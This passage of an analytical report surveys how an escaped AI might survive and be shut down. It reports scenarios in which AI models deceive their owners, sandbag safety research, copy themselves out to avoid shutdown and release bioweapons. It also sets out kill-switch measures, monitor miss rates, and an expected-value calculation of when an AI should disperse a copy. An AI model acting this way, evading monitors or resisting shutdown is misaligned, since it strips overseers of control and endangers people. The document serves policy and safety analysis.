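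The taxonomy is most useful for dealing with a newly escaped AI. Against a swarm, Class 1 measures may fail because they depend on the authorities controlling the infrastructure the AI needs. Turning off a cloud region would cut off legitimate customers but leave the TV boxes running.

A step-by-step response also takes time. Suppose officials spend a week working out who is attacking, as in RAND's exercise, and each copy needs 71 to 150 hours to make another, as Anthropic estimated for slow household devices. If none were removed, the number of copies would grow two- to fivefold that week.

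### Patches, customer checks and chip registers

Governments can also make ordinary machines harder for an AI to use. Patches and better passwords reduce the number of devices it can enter. Since April 2024, for example, British law has barred manufacturers from selling smart devices with easily guessed default passwords. Such rules do little about the insecure devices already in people's homes.

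Cloud providers can check who their customers are and how they pay. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Identity checks would make it harder for an AI to rent machines under a false name. They would work less well against an AI that used a stolen account or paid a willing person to rent the machines, so providers would also need to watch for unusual activity.

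Governments could use shipping records and company inventories to build a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, and could require the chips to report their location. This is feasible because few companies make such chips, whereas nobody could keep a similar record of every television box. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a stronger measure. According to Axios, chips would need a valid licence to run, so withdrawing the licence would stop them. Versions of the technology exist but are not yet secure enough against sophisticated attacks. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip had the technology.

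### MIRI's proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes much tighter controls. These are meant to stop people from building superintelligence, but they would also restrict a rogue AI.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check them remotely.

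At half of its ideal speed, an H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sixteen of them would take about four years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so the limit would make it hard for an AI to train a powerful successor in secret. The AI could still run, though, because even GLM-5.2 would fit within the limit at about 13 H100s, and the small models best suited to dispersal need far less.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, that better algorithms could weaken its limits, and that inspections might expose secrets. They still prefer these risks to a race towards superintelligence. They also think an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

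A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Gruetzemacher suggests that countries negotiate in advance how they would shut down AI systems in several jurisdictions at once. Vermeer thinks earlier planning would allow rapid local responses, so the United States would not have to choose between doing nothing and damaging infrastructure worldwide.

### Whether slow removal would be enough

These measures attack different levels of survival and work at very different speeds:

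| Measure | Level it mainly attacks | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Running copies, capacity and replacement | Almost at once where equipment fails |
| Internet shutdown | Capacity, and the spread of running copies | Hours to days |
| Hunter/killer AI | Running copies, and stored copies it can reach | Unknown |
| Cloud provider checks | Running copies and capacity | Minutes to days after finding an account |
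| Patches and passwords | New running copies | Weeks to years |
| Chip registers and licences | Capacity and replacement | Years, unless already in place |
| MIRI's treaty | Capacity and replacement | Years, unless already in place |

None of them could reliably erase a stored copy on a disconnected drive. This supports the view that cleanup is hopeless once copies have spread. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says of AI in general use that, because it runs on phones, laptops and data centres, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

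The opposing view is that defenders do not have to find every copy if the remaining ones are too weak to do much. Gruetzemacher accepts that society could begin to recover while a contained AI still existed, although recovery would be harder. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, because computation and physics would still limit it.

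The disagreement depends largely on whether the copies would stay weak. Suppose their number falls by 37 per cent a year, the median rate for Conficker, while the survivors move to faster machines. If the average machine's computing power doubles every two years, the copies' total power falls by about 11 per cent a year. If it doubles every year, their total power grows by 26 per cent a year. Total power stays constant if the doubling time is about 18 months.

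Slow removal therefore looks adequate for copies confined to devices like the TV boxes in Anthropic's tests, as long as defenders remove them faster than they replicate. It would fail if even a small share of the copies reached and stayed in data centres, where the chips are far faster. Defenders who accept a slow cleanup in people's homes would have to be much stricter with cloud providers and the owners of advanced chips.

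### Shutdown measures since September 2026

Companies have concentrated on stopping an AI before it leaves their systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its response procedures so that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

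Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its models. Researchers ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. An automatic shutdown is of little use against attacks the monitor doesn't detect.

In September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to study how to persuade or require developers of the most advanced models to build emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). In Congress, the main dispute is over who should control these mechanisms. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies. He opposes giving it to any government, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI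 models display*. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill of that name, ITPro reports.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers that include a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to notify the department of an incident and could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

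The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that companies offer to others. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. An order to a developer would also do little about a copy already running on somebody else's hardware. People can download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill as written would not affect models of that kind.

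## Scenarios in which physical survival matters, and those in which it does not

Most people who worry about a rogue AI imagine something more capable than weak copies on television boxes. Their scenarios differ in who hunts the AI, for how long, and whether it has to save a file, a running copy, a data centre or the factories that make new chips. In some scenarios nobody hunts it, so neither dispersal nor hardening would affect the outcome.

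None of these scenarios has happened. Most are based on argument, and a few are based on exercises in which people played out a crisis. Evidence from similar contests between human opponents also supports some of them.

### An AI that its owners protect

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story about how the next few years of AI might go. By the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain depends on a model, Agent-4, for most of its research. During training, Agent-4 has developed goals that differ from the company's, and it secretly works towards them. It also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it is well placed to escape. But it stays in its data centre, because as long as it seems loyal, the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor.

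OpenBrain does get a warning when an older model finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better with random noise disturbing its workings, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Worried researchers take the case to a committee of company and government officials. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

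In the "race" ending, which follows from that vote, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2028 the American government gives it special economic zones, where human workers build robot factories to its designs. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs make a secret bargain and create a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Drones then hunt down the last survivors in bunkers and on submarines.

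In AI 2027, the AI never needs a refuge. OpenBrain supplies its computing power, the government wants to protect it from China, and robots eventually replace the workers it needs. According to the scenario's short version, by the time the AI attacks, it has enough influence over the American government to make a shutdown very unlikely. Agent-4 tries to preserve itself as a group, but its individual copies do not mind being switched off, since that happens constantly in their work.

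A simple calculation shows why an AI in this position might not send out even one spare copy. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that its owners will eventually shut it down. Give its position as a trusted AI a value of 1, and life as a fugitive on scattered hardware a value of 0.1. If it stays put, its expected value is 0.7. If it also sends out a copy, and discovery would cost it everything, the expected value is

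(1 − *d*)(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.73(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the chance of discovery. The spare copy is worth the risk only if *d* is below about 4 per cent. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 60 per cent, the threshold rises to about 13 per cent. An AI that believed a committee was about to vote against it would therefore have more reason to escape than one that felt secure.

The story also has a "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and people stay in control. Whether the AI survives therefore depends on what its owners decide in the autumn of 2027, and a few months later it is probably too late for them to change their minds.

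Exercises give this scenario some support. A player in another tabletop game, which started about nine months before superintelligence, reported that AIs could take over through persuasion quite early because everyone who mattered already had an AI adviser. The player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. AI 2027 concedes that guessing a superhuman AI's strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but it claims that the political part of the story would still work if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist.

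The main remaining assumption is about the owners' behaviour. A company would plausibly ignore ambiguous evidence when a competitor is close behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes the race tighter by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. OpenBrain would lose its lead if it paused for more than a month.

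### A loss of influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI attacking them or plotting to take power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI could do nearly all the work, workers would lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

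Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster. Successful AI companies could then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the shift harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps on a basic income from the government, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

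Nobody hunts an AI in this scenario, and there may not be a particular AI to hunt. The data centres are legal businesses at known addresses. A government could physically switch them off at any time, but doing so would wreck the economy it depends on. Politicians who wanted to shut them down would have to persuade others to accept that damage, and a kill switch would be of little use if they could not.

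Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would put up with so much for so long. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. In his view, societies interpret new technologies and organise against them, and fear of advanced AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI itself arrives. If so, hunters would appear after all, as protest movements, saboteurs or newly elected governments. Large data centres would be their obvious targets, and the police and the courts would side with the owners.

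Jedlička is right that the scenario includes too little opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they mainly give reasons why resistance would fail. Jedlička's historical examples, which he offers only as illustrations, cannot show that it would succeed. The stability of the workers' share of income is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that economies have needed human labour so far, including during several decades of computers. The process that worries Kulveit and colleagues has not yet appeared in that figure.

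### A covert attack

An AI without protectors might try to attack before anyone noticed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell the best-known story of this kind in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company, works through people who do not know what they are helping, and eventually releases an engineered virus.

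In the book, Sable is a single mind with a long-term memory. The makers of a video version turned it into many separate copies, more like today's models. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that they made this change because the danger might not require a major technical breakthrough. Separate copies would be easier to scatter than a single mind, but they would have to keep cooperating.

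Such an AI needs to hide only until its attack succeeds, so it matters how long the preparations take. If investigators have a 1 per cent chance of discovering it each day, its chance of staying hidden is 74 per cent for a month, 16 per cent for six months and less than 0.1 per cent for two years. A hiding place that would be inadequate for a guerrilla movement could be good enough for a one-month plot. Investigators might also be unsure what they had found, like the players in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe.

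An attack that killed most people would also kill the workers who run the power stations and replace broken chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk, the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient" for AI systems that could do without these workers. Such systems would have their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots. Even if a plague killed everyone, they could maintain themselves, keep their power plants running and continue growing in number.

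No AI today is close to self-sufficient by that definition. An AI that attacked before it was self-sufficient would destroy its own supplies. If it secretly built up an industry first, it would have to hide for years, and an industry of that size is very hard to hide. AI 2027 avoids the problem because its AI builds the factories openly, with government permission, and attacks only when it no longer needs people.

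Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI could rebuild after a grid failure from as little as one solar-powered chip and one remotely operated robot that could scavenge parts and make more robots. The chip would be fairly easy to power. About 18 ordinary 400-watt solar panels in a sunny place, with batteries for the night, could run an H100 and its supporting equipment. A model as large as GLM-5.2 would need 13 chips and about 230 panels. The robot would be much harder to build, because no existing machine can make a copy of itself from scrap.

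Sceptics add that AIs only slightly smarter than people would still need human workers, and would lose a physical fight if caught. They consider three common replies weak: that such AIs could manipulate people on a huge scale, that they would become vastly more intelligent within months, or that they could quickly invent destructive nanotechnology. They accept, however, that an AI might cause a local disaster.

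The scenario is supported only by argument. Kraus (2025) makes a similar judgement about the whole book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The need for human workers seems the best reason to doubt that anything like today's models would attack quickly. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence would, since nobody knows how little equipment one would need to start its own economy.

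### One hidden copy after a worldwide shutdown

In the next scenario, people discover the AI and do nearly everything right. David Krueger, an AI researcher who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, described this scenario on LessWrong after taking part in a tabletop exercise based on AI 2027, held in Washington, D.C. The other players included well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience.

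The AI in the game very visibly went rogue. The players responded with an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but locking everything down took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand, perhaps by deceiving people or hacking, and they concluded that they had lost.

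The delay was clearly dangerous. Three months is long enough for 14 to 30 doublings at the rate Anthropic estimated for slow household devices, if nobody removes any copies. The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that an international shutdown might be too slow. But the players never had to hunt for the hidden AI, and it never had to rebuild, so their conclusion that a single survivor would win was only an opinion.

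Krueger has also argued, in a comment, that people could not stop a rogue AI at large from improving itself or taking over unless they tracked down or contained all its copies. The main objection is that a copy on weak hardware may be unable to rebuild while people keep improving their defences. A very capable model might also be too big for a few ordinary computers. One participant in an online discussion of AIs that survive on their own suggested that the weights of a future leading model could take up 5 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 63 H100s, which with supporting equipment would draw nearly 90 kilowatts, about as much as 70 American homes. If every known server had been unplugged, such a cluster would be unusual enough to attract attention, though investigators might struggle to tell it from an ordinary office by its electricity use alone.

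The AI would find it even harder to improve itself. At half their ideal speed, 63 H100s would take about a year to do 10²⁴ calculations, the limit on training in MIRI's proposed treaty. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, which leading developers have already exceeded, would take them about a century. Meanwhile, people could patch their software, trace missing chips and control new ones more carefully. The AI could try to earn or steal money for more hardware, but every job, payment and delivery would give investigators another chance to find it.

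This objection is strong against an AI that improves by the methods developers use now, but a superintelligence might discover much more efficient ones. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence evidently does not require a data centre. The AI might also need little hardware of its own if it could persuade people who have hardware to help it.

People could also have help from other AIs. Krueger thinks the players hurt their chances by unplugging the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. The researcher Paul Christiano has described a "strategy-stealing assumption", that AIs sharing human values could use any strategy open to a rogue AI. If so, the side with more resources would have the advantage, and one fugitive copy would have very few. Krueger is uneasy about relying on this, because people might have to hand over a great deal of power to the friendly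 AIs. After one AI had turned on it, a government would also have good reason to wonder which of the others it could trust.

In a different exercise, a capable American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the human side won easily. The two games differed in many ways, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether a pause begins before an AI escapes. In the same online discussion, another participant guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20 per cent less likely to work, a substantial reduction but one that would not make failure certain.

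Dispersal is better than hardening in this scenario, because governments would cut the power to a fortified data centre first. But if only a stored copy is left, the danger depends on whether someone finds it and decides to run it.

### Open war with AI-controlled forces

Hiding is much less useful to an AI that has to win a war. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* deliberately assumes that superintelligence is impossible. In its scenario, an AI takes power in one country through manipulation and human help, perhaps as adviser to a puppet politician. The AI then builds a large robot industry there and uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of robots against the rest of the world.

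Armies are now trying to destroy the AI, and the war could last for months or years. To keep fighting, the AI has to protect its data centres and the factories that replace its losses. It could not hide them for long, because factories need railways, power lines and a steady supply of materials. Hardening therefore matters more than in the earlier scenarios, mostly through air defences and guarded territory. Copies stored elsewhere would let the AI survive a defeat but would not help it win.

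How fast the factories could grow might matter as much as how well they could resist attack. AI 2027 puts the doubling time of a fully robotic economy at about a year initially. If so, attackers would have to destroy half of it every year just to stop it from growing. AI 2027 also speculates that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks, partly on the grounds that some plants and insects multiply that fast. In that case no known method of bombing could keep up. But the growth rates of plants and insects are very weak evidence of how fast anyone could build a chip factory, which now takes years.

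The closest thing to evidence is the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. After Allied bombers attacked its aircraft factories in early 1944, Germany moved production to hundreds of smaller sites, some of them underground. It built about 40,000 military aircraft that year, compared with about 25,000 the year before. The Allies then concentrated on bombing fuel plants. Aviation fuel production fell from about 175,000 tonnes in April 1944 to about 5,000 in September, and many of the new aircraft could not fly. Spreading out the factories had worked, but the aircraft still relied on a small number of fuel plants.

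An AI's factories would have a similar weakness if they all needed advanced chips from a few plants. In one of the tabletop exercises, conventional missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, became even more important because each month's production was a larger share of what was left. For example, if chip plants add 5 per cent to the world's stock each month and strikes destroy 80 per cent of that stock, a month's production equals 25 per cent of the remainder. Attacking the data centres without controlling the chip plants would leave open the quickest route to recovery.

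### A war that wrecks the grid and the chip supply

An AI might also lose everything it depends on in a war that was not about stopping it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes a hypothetical war of this kind in 2030. An American AI takes control of the country's defences, a Chinese AI responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other. The fighting does not directly harm people, but it leaves almost all advanced technology unusable, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century.

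The speed and completeness of that collapse are fictional, but a nuclear war between great powers could do similar damage to particular countries. It could shut down the AI without anyone hunting it. A fortified data centre would soon run out of diesel unless it had its own power station, and even then it would depend on spare parts from a ruined economy. Scattered copies would lose electricity and network connections along with the homes and offices around them.

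Copies that are each divided among several machines would be especially fragile. A botnet of Kimwolf's size could hold 133,000 copies, each spread over 15 television boxes. If every box has an 80 per cent chance of still having power and a connection, independently of the others, all 15 boxes work for about 3.5 per cent of the copies, or roughly 4,700. If the chance for each box falls to 50 per cent, about four copies are left. Real power cuts affect whole districts at a time, so copies with all their boxes in a town that kept its power would do better than this.

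Replacing lost equipment might take many years. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they all buy their most important machines from ASML, a Dutch company. An AI with enough robots might rebuild this industry, but it would already be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Any other AI's survival would depend on whether human survivors restored the power and the factories.

The AI's weights would probably outlast the machines that could run them. Copies on disconnected drives might survive the war, and a few might still be readable a decade later. Dispersal would then have preserved the weights without keeping the AI running, and people who had only just restored their electricity would need it for things other than running the AI.

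This scenario rests on argument, although parts of it are easy to check, such as how long generators run and how concentrated the chip industry is. It is uncertain how much of the world such a war would spare. If some regions still had working grids and data centres, a copy there could keep running, so an AI would gain more from spreading across continents than across a single country.

### An AI that a state shelters

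A government might also protect a rogue AI from everyone else. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told Gulf News that he could imagine things getting out of hand if people shut a model down in one place and it kept "popping up over in Russia", where they could not reach it. His objection that few places could host the most capable models is weaker here, because a state willing to host one could provide a suitable data centre.

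A government might host the AI because it wanted the AI's military or scientific abilities, did not believe the AI was dangerous, or refused to take orders from a rival. Foreign governments would then be the ones hunting the AI for as long as the host protected it. If they feared a war with the host too much to attack, the AI could keep running openly in a known building. It would have little need to disperse, although a few copies elsewhere would protect it if the host changed its mind.

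Foreign governments would have to bargain for a shutdown, and what they could offer might matter more than their ability to bomb targets. In the exercise where a pause succeeded, the United States proposed it, and China had good reason to accept because it expected to lose the race otherwise. In a second game, China wanted the pause, but it had less computing power and fewer allies to bargain with, and could not offer much to an American government that was ahead and unworried. The AIs won that game easily. The player who reported this thought the late start had also left China too little time, and another participant thought China could have acted more boldly.

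RAND's figures on sanctuary and the case of LockBit's leader are good evidence that a willing host helps fugitives, at least human ones. But this protection can end quickly, as it did for the Greek guerrillas when Yugoslavia closed its border.

An AI would be even more exposed to a change of policy than the Greek guerrillas were, because its host would control its electricity and could also change its instructions to serve the host's purposes. In the game that China lost, physical control of the computers became important during a struggle inside an American AI company, because whoever had it could write the AI's instructions. The AI would be safer if it gained influence over the host's leaders, much as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, and outsiders might not be able to tell when that had happened.

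### The scenarios compared

An AI could move from one of these scenarios to another. For example, if OpenBrain's committee had voted the other way and Agent-4 had already sent out a copy, the first scenario in the table would have become the fourth.

| Scenario | Who hunts the AI, and for how long | What has to survive | Strategy that serves the AI better | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its owners trust it | Nobody, while the trust lasts | Capacity, which the owners supply | Neither | Argument, with some support from exercises |
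| People gradually lose influence | Nobody, unless a political backlash begins | No particular AI | Neither | Argument |
| Covert attack | Investigators, from discovery until the attack succeeds | Running copies before the attack, replacement after it | Dispersal and concealment at first | Argument |
| One hidden copy after a worldwide shutdown | Most governments, perhaps for years | A running copy, then enough capacity to rebuild | Dispersal | One exercise for the slow shutdown, argument for what follows |
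| Open war | Armies, for months or years | Capacity and replacement | Hardening, with factories spread out | Argument, with evidence from the bombing of Germany |
| War that wrecks grids and chip supply | Possibly nobody | Power, spare parts and replacement | Neither for running copies, dispersal for stored ones | Argument, with evidence about fuel and chip supply |
| A state shelters it | Foreign governments, until the host gives way | Whatever the host is willing to run | A known site under the host's protection | Evidence from guerrilla wars and criminal gangs, and exercises |
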